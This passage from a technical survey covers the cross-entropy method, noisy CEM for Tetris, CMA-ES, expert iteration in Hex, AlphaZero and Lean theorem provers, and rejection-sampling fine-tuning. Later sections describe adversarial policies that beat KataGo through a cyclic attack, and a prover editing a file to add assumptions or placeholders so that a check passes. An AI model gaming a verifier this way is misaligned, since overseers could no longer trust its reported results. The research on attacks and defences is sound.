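| 5 | 2.00 | 1.69, 1.90, 0.13, 0.71, 0.56 |

After these five rounds, a final 100,000 samples gave a probability of 0.0000134 with an estimated relative error of 3%. Plain simulation needed 100 million samples for the same precision, which took about 6,350 seconds instead of 3 on the computer De Boer and colleagues used. The third link's mean hardly changes, which suggests that its length has little effect on whether the shortest route is long.

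The method becomes less reliable as the number of variables grows. Kroese and colleagues tried it on 80 biased coins, each with a 10% chance of heads, to estimate the chance of getting at least 48 heads. The true value is about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. With five rounds of 10,000 samples and a final round of 50,000, the estimate was typically 3 × 10⁻²⁸, less than half the true value. The best sampling distribution gives every coin about a 60% chance of heads, but the fitted chances were scattered widely around that. The likelihood ratio is a product of 80 factors, one per coin, so small errors in the fit multiply. Kroese and colleagues report that increasing the number of samples per round to 100,000 or so helps considerably.

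### Dropping the likelihood ratio

Rubinstein soon turned the method into an optimizer. A random guess almost never hits the best solution to a hard problem, so hitting it is a rare event, and a distribution that makes the event likely is also a way of finding the solution. The steps stay nearly the same, but there is no target level at which the threshold stops rising, and the refit no longer uses the likelihood ratio. De Boer and colleagues explain that the starting distribution of a search is arbitrary, so correcting back to it would be meaningless. (Some methods for designing proteins put the ratio back, to guard against a flawed predictor.)

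Weighting samples by the likelihood ratio makes each refit approximate the original distribution restricted to high scores, so a later round can correct a bad fit. If the ratio is dropped, each round selects from the previous model's samples, so selection compounds, as the reweighting rule describes, and fitting errors compound too.

In the waiting-time example, with unlimited samples and a loop that keeps the longest 10% of waits, both versions reach a mean of 3.3 after one round. After three rounds, the mean is 20.8 with the ratio and 36 without it. An exponential curve fitted to the selected waits puts too much probability on very long ones, and without the ratio each round builds on the last round's excess.

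Small samples also lose variety by chance, as in genetic drift. For problems with 100 or more yes-or-no variables, De Boer and colleagues suggest drawing five to ten samples per variable and keeping about the best 1%, which is only 5 to 10 elites when there are 100 variables.

### How a bell curve stalls on a slope

For continuous variables, the usual model is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which the loop refits to the mean and variance of the elites. The compounding error then works in the opposite direction, and the search can stop even though there are better solutions further along the direction it was moving.

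Take one variable x and a score that always rises with x. Let the loop keep the top fraction q of an unlimited number of samples. The cutoff lies z standard deviations above the mean, with z = 1.28 for the top 10%. Writing φ for the height of the standard bell curve, the upper tail has these properties, measured in units of the current standard deviation:

distance of the tail's mean from the old mean: d = φ(z)/q = 1.755

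variance of the tail: c = 1 + z·d − d² = 0.169

So the mean advances by 1.755 standard deviations, and the new standard deviation is √0.169, or 0.41, times the old one. The next step is 0.41 times as long, the one after that 0.41 times as long again, and the total distance is a geometric series:

d·(1 + √c + c + …) = d/(1 − √c) = 1.755/0.589 ≈ 2.98

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
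| Mean | 0 | 1.75 | 2.48 | 2.77 | 2.90 | 2.95 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The mean never moves more than about three initial standard deviations from its start, however long the method runs. Bosman and Grahl (2006) derived this limit in *Matching Inductive Search Bias and Problem Structure in Continuous Estimation–of–Distribution Algorithms*. It holds for any steadily rising score, steep or shallow, because the selection depends only on ranks. Gentler selection lowers the limit. Their formula gives 2.0 standard deviations for keeping the best half of the samples and 3.9 for keeping the best 1%.

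The refit causes this collapse. The selected samples have a sharp lower edge and a long upper tail, and a bell curve with the same mean and variance makes that upper tail too thin. The next round therefore produces too few samples with much higher values. Chance plays no part, and selection alone doesn't explain the collapse, because a model that copied the selected samples exactly would, after ten rounds, produce only values beyond 6.4 initial standard deviations.

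With unlimited samples, restoring the likelihood ratio would remove the limit. The mean would pass 2.98 in the third round and keep going, though more and more slowly. In practice this works poorly, because the ratios have infinite variance once the sampling curve is much narrower than the original.

Bosman and Grahl also tested the plain loop on a very easy problem, minimizing x² with all starting points between −10 and −5, and it stalled before reaching zero. They note that a larger population does not help when the optimum lies outside the starting range. Around a peak, however, the shrinkage is useful because it concentrates the samples on the best point.

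### The Tetris experiments

Tetris became the best-known test of the method. The program scores the board that would result from each possible placement of the current piece, then chooses the placement with the best score. The score is a weighted sum of features such as column heights and the number of holes, so learning to play means finding good weights. Most researchers use a simplified game in which the program picks a column and an orientation and the piece drops straight into place.

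Szita and Lőrincz (2006) applied the cross-entropy method to 21 such weights in *Learning Tetris using the noisy cross-entropy method*. Thiery and Scherrer (2009) repeated the work and describe the setup in *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy*. Each weight started with a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. In every round, Szita and Lőrincz drew 100 weight vectors, played one game with each, and refitted the means and variances to the best 10. They then played 30 games with the mean weights to measure progress.

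They compared the plain method with two versions that added a number, which they called noise, to every variance after each refit. In one version the noise was a constant 4. In the other it started at 5 and fell by 0.1 per round, reaching zero at round 50. The version with decreasing noise produced their best player, which completed an average of 350,000 rows, give or take 37%. Earlier reinforcement-learning programs with essentially the same features had completed between about 3,000 and 7,000.

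The three experiments took a month, so Szita and Lőrincz ran each version only once. Thiery and Scherrer wrote a faster simulator and ran each version ten times:

| Noise added to the variance | Average rows at the end of a run, across ten runs |
|---|---|
| None | 100 to 3,000, with no further progress after about round 20 |
| Constant | 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Decreasing | 5,000 to 250,000 |

The repeated runs confirmed that adding noise helps. Even the worst run with constant noise scored more than 30 times as high as the best run without noise. But the original ranking of the two kinds of noise was reversed. Constant noise did better on average than decreasing noise and was far more consistent, so Thiery and Scherrer recommend it to anyone who can do only one run. The single best run again used decreasing noise, and its score of 240,000 rows is compatible with the earlier 350,000 given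 the margins of error.

The slope calculation shows why a constant addition works. If each refit leaves 0.169 of the variance and the user adds 4, the variance settles where V = 0.169·V + 4, or about 4.8. The standard deviation stays near 2.2, and the mean can keep moving by about 3.9 per round indefinitely. Real Tetris has 21 weights and an irregular score, so these numbers are only a guide. Under decreasing noise, the addition stops at round 50 and the variance collapses again, so each run ends close to where it was at that point. That would fit the wide spread in the results, though Thiery and Scherrer did not test this.

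Constant noise is normally a drawback because it prevents the samples from settling closely around the best point. It may be less of a problem in Tetris. Boumaza (2013) points out in *How to design good Tetris players* that scaling all the weights by the same factor changes none of the program's decisions. If the weights grow during a run, a fixed amount of noise therefore matters less and less.

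One game is a very rough measure of a player, and some of the ten elites in each round were just lucky. When Thiery and Scherrer played more games per vector, the runs needed fewer rounds but didn't produce better players. Luck in one game doesn't carry over to the next game with the same weights, so it weakens selection without pushing it toward particular weights. An error that consistently favored certain weights would push selection toward them.

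Better features raised the scores much more than better noise did. Thiery and Scherrer took six features from Pierre Dellacherie's hand-tuned player, which averaged 5.2 million rows on their simulator. Setting the weights with the cross-entropy method raised the average to 17 million. Adding two features of their own, the depth of holes and the number of rows containing holes, raised it to 35 million. These runs, one per feature set, used constant noise and took about a month. The resulting program won the Tetris event of the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition.

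The cross-entropy method later lost its lead. Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer, in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris*, averaged 100 runs of each method on the full board. The cross-entropy method with constant noise reached 20 million rows after 1.7 billion simulated moves. A reinforcement-learning method that trains a classifier to choose moves reached 21 million rows after 256 million moves, and its best player averaged 51 million rows. The cross-entropy method needs more moves because it plays whole games to judge each set of weights, and games get longer as the players improve.

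### Measuring variance from the old mean

To add a fixed variance, the user has to guess the right amount. Bosman and Grahl let the loop adjust it instead. They multiply the fitted variance by a factor that grows by about 11% after a round that improves the best score and shrinks by 10% after a round that doesn't. On a slope with a 10% cutoff, this factor has to reach about 5.9 to stop the variance from shrinking.

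They also give a way to tell a slope from a peak. Near a peak, the samples closest to the center of the bell curve tend to score best, so a sample's probability correlates strongly with its score. On a slope, samples on one side of the center score better and those on the other side score worse, so the correlation is weak. In their five-dimensional example, the rank correlation had a strength of 0.97 around a peak and 0.33 on a slope. The loop widens the curve only when the correlation is weak.

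*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) calculates the variance of the elites around the old mean, the point the samples came from, whereas the cross-entropy method calculates it around the elites' own mean. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, calls this difference subtle but the most important one between the two updates. On the slope above, the variance around the old mean is 1 + z·d, or 3.25, compared with 0.169 around the new one. A full refit would therefore multiply the standard deviation by 1.8 instead of 0.41. Around a peak, the best samples lie close to the old mean, so the same formula shrinks the variance, as it should.

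The full algorithm moves only part of the way toward this new estimate in each round, so it can work with as few as nine samples. It also tracks correlations between variables, so its distribution can stretch in any direction, whereas the Tetris experiments used a separate variance for each weight. To control the overall scale, it adds up the recent moves of the mean. The scale increases when the moves point the same way, as they do on a slope, and decreases when they cancel out. Hansen designed this control so that the logarithm of the scale doesn't change on average when selection is random. The cross-entropy refit lacks this property, so genetic drift tends to shrink its variance.

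Hansen acknowledges that CMA-ES can still end at a local optimum, even though it prevents the samples from converging too early. Its scale control also falls short of the best settings when scores are very noisy, as they are in Tetris. With large populations and a wide starting distribution, the choice of mean may make little difference. On SZ-Tetris, a restricted version of the game, Jaśkowski, Szubert and colleagues (2015) found that CMA-ES could match a simple hand-coded player that had beaten the cross-entropy method. This is encouraging, but CMA-ES and the cross-entropy method differ in too many ways to credit the result to the variance formula alone.

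*CEM-RL* (2018), which uses the loop to train controllers by reinforcement learning, combines the remedies by measuring variance from the old mean and adding a little extra variance.

### Current uses

The cross-entropy method remains a general-purpose optimizer for problems where solutions are easy to score but gradients are hard to calculate. *A Cross-Entropy Approach to the Domination Problem and Its Variants* uses it to find small sets of nodes in a network such that every node outside the set has a neighbor in it. A fast heuristic turns the current probabilities into valid solutions, so the loop doesn't waste samples on invalid sets.

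Robotics researchers use the method to plan with a learned model, a neural network that predicts the results of a robot's actions. The planner draws many sequences of actions from a Gaussian, predicts the outcome of each, and refits the Gaussian to the best ones. After a few rounds, the robot carries out the first action or two and plans again from its new position. Early collapse does less harm here, because the planner can widen the distribution each time it replans. But the score is now a prediction, so the loop favors sequences that the model overrates as well as those that would work.

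## Expert iteration in board games and theorem proving

In *expert iteration*, a neural network suggests moves, a slower search improves on them, and developers train the network to imitate the search, so the next search starts from better suggestions. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) set out the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, using the board game Hex. They call the network the apprentice and the search the expert.

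### Learning Hex from a tree search

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of stones. The expert was *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many continuations of the current position. Each simulation follows moves that have done well so far or that the search has rarely tried, until it reaches a new position. The search then estimates who is winning there, at first by playing random moves to the end of the game, and records the result for every move that led to that position. After 10,000 simulations, the program plays the move it has explored most.

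One round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself to supply positions.
2. The expert searches from each position.
3. The developers train a new apprentice to predict what the expert found.
4. The new apprentice guides the next expert, which gives each move a bonus of 100·p(a)/(n(a) + 1).

Here p(a) is the apprentice's probability for move a, and n(a) is the number of simulations that have included it, so the bonus shrinks as the search accumulates results for that move.

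The simplest training target is the move the expert chose. Anthony and colleagues compared it with the share of simulations that went to each move. Training on the shares minimizes the same cross-entropy as any maximum-likelihood refit, with the shares as the selected distribution. Networks trained on the two targets predicted the expert's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%. But the one trained on the shares was 50 Elo points stronger, so it should score about 57% against the other. When two moves are almost equally good, their shares are similar, so training on the shares penalizes confusing them only slightly and concentrates on positions where the choice matters.

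After 400,000 training moves, the apprentice playing without search was about as strong as the search it had learned from, winning 87 of 162 games against it. Adding the apprentice to the search produced an expert that beat the original in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%.

Anthony and colleagues ran the full loop from this point, and it learned stronger play faster than REINFORCE did from the same starting network. Later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion with a hand-built theorem prover, when both used 10,000 simulations. It won 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many. A newer version of MoHex, which they could not test, was about 250 Elo points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on a larger board.

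### The loop in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero applies the same idea on a much larger scale. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, it starts from random weights and plays both sides of every game, using search to choose the moves. A single network gives a probability p(a) for each move and a value v, its estimate of the final result between −1 and 1. Training minimizes

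(z − v)² − Σ π(a)·log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result, π(a) comes from the search's visit counts, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. The result z is exact because the rules of the game determine it. The search targets are less certain, because the search judges unfinished positions by the network's own value estimates.

AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, adopted a new network only if it won at least 55% of test games against the old one. AlphaZero drops this test and updates one network continually. In 100 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. In 100 shogi games against the champion program Elmo, it won 90 and lost 8.

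### What search adds to filtering

A filter that keeps winning games can only work with games the network already plays. Search can build a better target than any game in the sample. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate

π(a) = p(a)·λ/(α − q(a))

where q(a) is the value the search found for move a, λ shrinks as the number of simulations grows, and α makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the reweighting rule again, with a selection weight of λ/(α − q(a)).

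Suppose the network assigns 1% probability to a good move with value 0.8 and 99% to a worse move with value 0.5. At λ = 0.1, which takes about 100 simulations if the formula's exploration constant is 1, the good move's target probability is 67%. For a single move, this is no better than filtering, since drawing 110 moves from the network and keeping the best would also pick the good move 67% of the time.

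Search has an advantage over a sequence of moves. If a win requires five consecutive moves, each with a probability of 1%, only one sampled game in ten billion contains all five, and a filter on finished games would have nothing to keep. Search can raise the probability of each move separately, provided it estimates a higher value for that move. Anthony and colleagues describe the resulting sequences as "potentially far away from the apprentice policy". Training on them leads to games that the first network would almost never have played.

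The formula multiplies by p(a), so a move with probability zero stays at zero. Grill and colleagues also point out that the target improves only for moves the search has tried at least once. AlphaGo Zero therefore adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, while the Hex program tries every available move at least once.

### Feeding proofs back into the prover

In formal theorem proving, mathematicians write statements and proofs in a language such as Lean, usually as a series of commands called *tactics*. The score comes from a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. In self-play, the difficulty rises automatically because the opponent improves at the same pace as the player. A prover has no opponent to adjust the difficulty, and when a statement is far beyond its ability, it finds no proof and has nothing to learn from.

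Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, addressed this by adding statements of varied difficulty to the loop, which did not need to come with proofs. Their language model suggested tactics, and a search assembled them into proofs. After each round, they retrained the same base model on human proof steps plus every distinct step from the successful proofs of all rounds so far. Removing duplicates across rounds was important for keeping the loop stable. It also means that a step counts only once in training, however often the model finds it.

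The model also learned to predict how long the rest of a proof would be, and the search tried the goals with short predictions first. The search therefore favored short proofs, although Lean accepts long ones too. Over the rounds, the average length of the proofs it found in the training set fell from 4.8 steps to 4.0, while the number of statements it proved rose from 17,390 to 19,476.

On held-out statements from Lean's mathematical library, the success rate for a single attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6% over eight rounds, with smaller gains in later rounds. *Pass@64*, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, rose from 72.0% to 75.8%, so the final model could also prove some statements that the first model would have missed in 64 attempts.

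To test the effect of graded difficulty, Polu and colleagues generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels and supplied proofs only for a separate set of 100 easy ones. The loop proved 6 of the 800 inequalities at the hardest level, while repeated search without retraining proved none. That is a small number, but it shows that the prover could build on easier proofs to reach statements it could not prove before. The approach had limits, though, as the loop solved only 100 of the 327 competition-style problems that the team formalized by hand.

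Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a model to supply its training problems automatically. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it trained on about 80 million statements that the model had translated into Lean. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof generates variants and runs the training loop on those alone. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three problems, including the hardest.

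Gains per round can be much larger when the starting model is new to the subject. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *OptProver*, adapted a prover for competition problems to undergraduate optimization theory:

| Stage | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.25% | 32.00% |
| After two rounds of expert iteration | 28.75% | 50.00% |
| After further training on preferred steps | 37.75% | 55.25% |

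Most of the improvement from expert iteration came in the first round. Simply training on formalized textbook proofs made the model worse. It learned to imitate their style and suggested valid steps that didn't advance the proof. Li and colleagues therefore had the model search for its own proofs of library theorems and trained it on those, along with textbook and exercise material.

In the last stage, Li and colleagues train the model to prefer steps from completed proofs over alternatives that did not lead to a proof within the search budget. They acknowledge that some of those alternatives might have worked with more computing time. Lean still checks proofs exactly, but the selection now also favors steps that lead to a proof quickly.

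Other recent provers also learn from failed attempts. *OProver* (2026) describes a training collection with 6.86 million checked proofs, plus records of failed attempts, Lean's error messages and the repairs. The prover's new proofs and repairs go back into the collection after each round. *Compile to Compress* (2026) uses a balanced mix of repaired proofs and proofs that were right the first time. It collects fresh failures each round because the prover's mistakes change as it improves.

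Specialized retraining is no longer necessary for top results. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose language models access to Lean and let them keep revising their proofs without changing their weights. GPT-5.2 solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition this way. Seed-Prover 1.5, which was trained to use proof tools, had solved eleven, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). On 100 algebra problems at doctoral level or beyond, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90, the inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43, and the specialized prover Leanstral 1.5 solved 34.

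### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns from self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker program to beat it. They froze KataGo, had the attacker play against it, and trained only on the attacker's moves. The attacker could also query KataGo's network to predict its replies.

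The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to end the game too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained a second attacker. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This *cyclic attack* won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a clearly superhuman level, it won 97.3%. Even with 10 million simulations per move, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games (72%).

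The attacker loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the attack from the attacker's game records and, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's training score was always correct because the rules determined who won each game. But in games against the attacker, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before. Its developer explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn how to judge them. What it learns about fights between ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough to ring-shaped ones.

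The covariance rule suggests why more self-play did not fix this. Selection can improve the handling of rings only if better handling goes with more wins in the sampled games. When neither side tries to build or attack rings, that covariance is close to zero. Anthony and colleagues had argued that search keeps expert iteration from overfitting to the current opponent because it examines several replies to each move. In Go, the search does this too, but it evaluates the resulting positions with the same network that misevaluates rings.

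### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of the program's self-play games to start from positions with a cyclic attack in progress. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a later version that used only 32 simulations per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 simulations per move.

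Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses by training new attackers against each:

| Defense | Attacker | KataGo-style program's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, December 2023 version | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on cyclic positions, May 2024 version | Another retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
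| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | New attacker from outside the rounds | 512 | 81% |
| A transformer network in place of a convolutional one | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. Against the December 2023 version, the attack's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 simulations, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. After nine rounds, the defended program also beat nearly all the attacks it had trained on. But it learned each variation of the ring without learning the general idea, which Go players can easily explain to a beginner. Producing the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender, so adding more rounds would take a lot of computing.

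Practice on rings left other gaps. One new attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations. It got that version to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition then prevented recapture. KataGo's developer says that this rule almost never affects the right move, and that the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule is changed.

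The transformer result rules out convolutional networks, which process the board in small patches, as the sole cause. Self-play, which Tseng and colleagues consider a likely remaining cause, can't be the whole explanation either, because a network trained on human games was also vulnerable. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained networks on a million games between strong human players and tested them on 24 games from the cyclic attacker. The attack probability was 70.44% for a convolutional network and 23.91% for a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Human games presumably contain few rings too, so the common problem may be narrow training data, whether it comes from self-play or from humans. The test used existing games, so the attacker couldn't adapt to these networks, and Tseng and colleagues found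 that defending against a fixed attack is much easier than defending against one that adapts.

### What an exact proof checker leaves open

A prover can have blind spots as well, but they do less harm. KataGo plays its move whether or not its judgment is right, whereas Lean checks every proof before anyone relies on it. A gap in the prover's experience therefore leads to a missing proof and not to a false one. (Verifiers that make systematic errors are a different matter.)

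However, the check must cover the original statement. A prover that can edit the file could add an assumption or leave a placeholder for an unfinished step. Moalla and colleagues use SafeVerify, a tool that compares the finished proof with the original statement and rejects proofs that do either.

No such tool can confirm that the statement means what its writer intended. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that an audit of miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems, found systematic mismatches between the Lean statements and the original problems. Moalla and colleagues ran their system on 236 statements listed as open research problems. It settled eight and also found several mistakes in the statements by producing short disproofs. The Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, was false because it lacked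 a hypothesis.

Selection can make such mistakes more common in the training data. Suppose 5% of machine-translated statements are trivial by accident, and the prover solves 90% of these but only 30% of the others. The trivial statements then make up 14% of those it proves and trains on. That share falls back toward 5% as the prover gets better at the others. Until then, the main harm may be wasted training, since the proofs are still valid.

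The disproofs that Moalla and colleagues found expose only mistakes that make a statement false. If a mistake makes a statement easier but leaves it true, Lean accepts a proof of it, and only someone who compares the statement with the original problem will notice the mistake.

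## Fine-tuning language models on their own correct solutions

When the right answer to a question is known, developers of language models can often skip the search that expert iteration relies on. They sample complete solutions from the model and fine-tune it on those that end in the right answer. This takes little compute and needs little or no human-written reasoning. But a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and long training often makes the correct solutions less varied.

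### From STaR to rejection-sampling fine-tuning

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, in repeated rounds. In each round, the model was given a few worked examples and wrote one step-by-step solution to every training question. The researchers kept the solutions with the right final answer and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them, rather than the latest version, to avoid overfitting. The newly trained model then wrote the next round's solutions.

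As in theorem proving, the loop stalls when the model stops solving new problems. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model a second try at each question it had failed, with the right answer as a hint. If the model then wrote reasoning that reached that answer, they added the reasoning to the training data without the hint.

| Accuracy of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | GSM8K (grade-school math) |
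|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to give the answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| Loop without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| Loop with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The best CommonsenseQA result nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times larger. Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until accuracy leveled off, which on GSM8K took 36 rounds, plus 10 more with hints. Even then, the training data covered only 28.7% of the GSM8K problems.

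The method's current name, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, comes from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Their version has a single round. They first fine-tuned LLaMA models on human solutions to GSM8K problems, then had each model write 100 solutions per training problem. They discarded solutions with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation and kept one for each distinct list of equations. Finally, they fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the human solutions and the new ones they had kept.

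Fine-tuning on its own correct solutions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%, but the 33-billion-parameter model stayed at about 54.5%. The larger model solved the training problems 89 times out of 100, but its correct solutions contained only 2.8 distinct equation lists per problem, compared with 5.3 for the smaller model. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the larger model had overfitted the training set. Pooling distinct solutions from several models worked better and raised the smaller model's accuracy to 49.3%.

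ReST-EM, from *Beyond Human Data* (2023), returned to repeated rounds and applied them to math and programming. Like STaR, it refits the base model each round. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities, here the reasoning behind correct answers, and refitting a model to them. ReST-EM brought significant gains with modest resources, but *Beyond Human Data* warns that it can overfit and leaves a gap between the model's accuracy and its pass@k.

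*RAFT* (2023) used a reward function instead of an answer key. It describes its loop as repeatedly learning from the best of K samples, so the effect of selection compounds from round to round. Sampling and training are separate steps, which saves memory and lets developers check the selected outputs for signs that the model is exploiting the reward.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is now a standard part of building reasoning models. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) cites the technical reports of Qwen3, Kimi and GLM-5 as examples, along with DeepSeek-R1, where it serves as a warm-up before reinforcement learning.

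That later stage, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), uses the same kind of verifier but draws fresh solutions as the model changes. Its most common algorithm, GRPO, draws several solutions to each problem, then makes those scoring above their average more likely and the others less likely. Most of the evidence on lost variety comes from RLVR.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

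Filtering solutions with an answer key tests only the final answer. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30% of the questions and guesses on the rest. It would guess correctly on another 14%, so about a third of the solutions that pass the filter would contain bad reasoning.

Zelikman and colleagues found many such cases. In a typical one, the model stated that the answer must have some property and asserted that the chosen option had it, without explaining why. Hints add a similar risk, because a model that has been given the answer can write a justification that would not have led to it.

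Drawing more samples makes a lucky guess more likely. A model that guesses ten times among five options has an 89% chance of being right at least once. If the model cannot solve a question, every solution that passes the filter is a lucky guess, and the model has nothing better to learn from. When Zelikman and colleagues tried more samples at a higher *temperature*, a setting that makes sampling more random, the resulting models were consistently worse. In the addition task, the written working became meaningless and the models stopped improving.

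The reasoning can still improve on average. Zelikman and colleagues took questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training, and asked 20 people to rank the explanations. The participants were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the earlier one. They also preferred it to explanations written by people, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of getting good explanations from crowdworkers.

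Checking more than the final answer helps. Yuan and colleagues ran the arithmetic in each solution through Python, which catches wrong calculations but not misreadings of the problem. A proof checker verifies every step, so a formal proof cannot pass by luck.

Filtering also discards wrong attempts that could be useful. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, joined selected wrong attempts to correct solutions, placing a prompt to reflect between them. Training on these combined examples consistently beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning, especially on hard problems.

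### Why variety should survive, and why it often doesn't

Under the equal-weight rule, selection with an exact verifier should never change the relative odds of two correct solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method A 30% of the time and by a rare method B 3% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, after one round 91% of its solutions use A and 9% use B, so B is three times as common as before but the odds of A to B are still 10 to 1.

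In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of variety to two biases. The first, *selection bias*, comes from limited sampling. In their model, a correct solution earns a reward only if it turns up in the sample. With eight samples, method A turns up 94% of the time but method B only 22%. In the other 78% of cases, training treats B like a wrong answer. This is worse than genetic drift, which on average favors neither method.

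The second bias, which Gai and colleagues call *reinforcement bias*, is that a correct solution gains probability in proportion to what it already had. If correct solution A goes from 30% to 60%, for example, correct solution B goes from 3% to 6%, so A is still ten times as likely as B. This doesn't change their measure of diversity, which depends only on each solution's share of the total probability of correct solutions. In their model, then, only selection bias reduces variety.

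Actual gradient steps can favor likely solutions more strongly than this. Consider a model with three possible outputs: A, B and a wrong answer. Each output x has an adjustable number z(x), and its probability p(x) is proportional to e^z(x). If P is the total probability of a correct answer, then for a correct solution x

gradient of P with respect to z(x) = p(x)·(1 − P)

The odds would stay at 10 to 1 only if both numbers rose equally, but A's rises ten times as fast. Even with unlimited samples, if we follow the gradient in tiny steps until the model is right 90% of the time, the odds reach 39 to 1 and B falls from 3% to 2.2%. Exact reweighting would have raised B to 8.2%.

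Training to convergence on one large, fixed set of solutions would return the odds to 10 to 1, the ratio in the data. RLVR has no such fixed ratio because it keeps drawing new samples from the changed model. In a real network, solutions share weights, so the size of the effect will differ.

Long training on a small, fixed set of solutions pushes the model toward the best possible fit, which gives no probability to any solution outside the set. STaR and ReST-EM restart from the base model each round, which limits how many training steps accumulate but cannot bring back solutions missing from the data.

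Easy problems make all of this worse. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, 100 samples of each yield about 90 correct solutions to the first and one to the second. Without a limit on the number of solutions kept per problem, the model trains mostly on problems it already solves easily. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes one method that duplicates correct solutions to harder problems, and another that uses edit distance to select solutions that differ from one another.

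Yuan and colleagues keep only one solution per equation list, which also protects variety. Method B would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples, and it would then contribute one training example, the same as A. Removing duplicates improved results for three of the four models they compared and made training much faster.

### One attempt against many

To measure lost variety, researchers compare pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, with pass@k for a large k. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, then

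pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 92% on that problem. Pass@k for a large k therefore depends mostly on the problems a model rarely solves, where losing one rare method can matter a great deal.

Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large k, in some cases below that of the base model. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, traced how this develops during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 math problems, with eight attempts per problem in each of 20 passes through the data, then drew 256 solutions to each test problem. These are the averages for two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath:

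| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 passes | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 passes | 37.7% | 70.6% |

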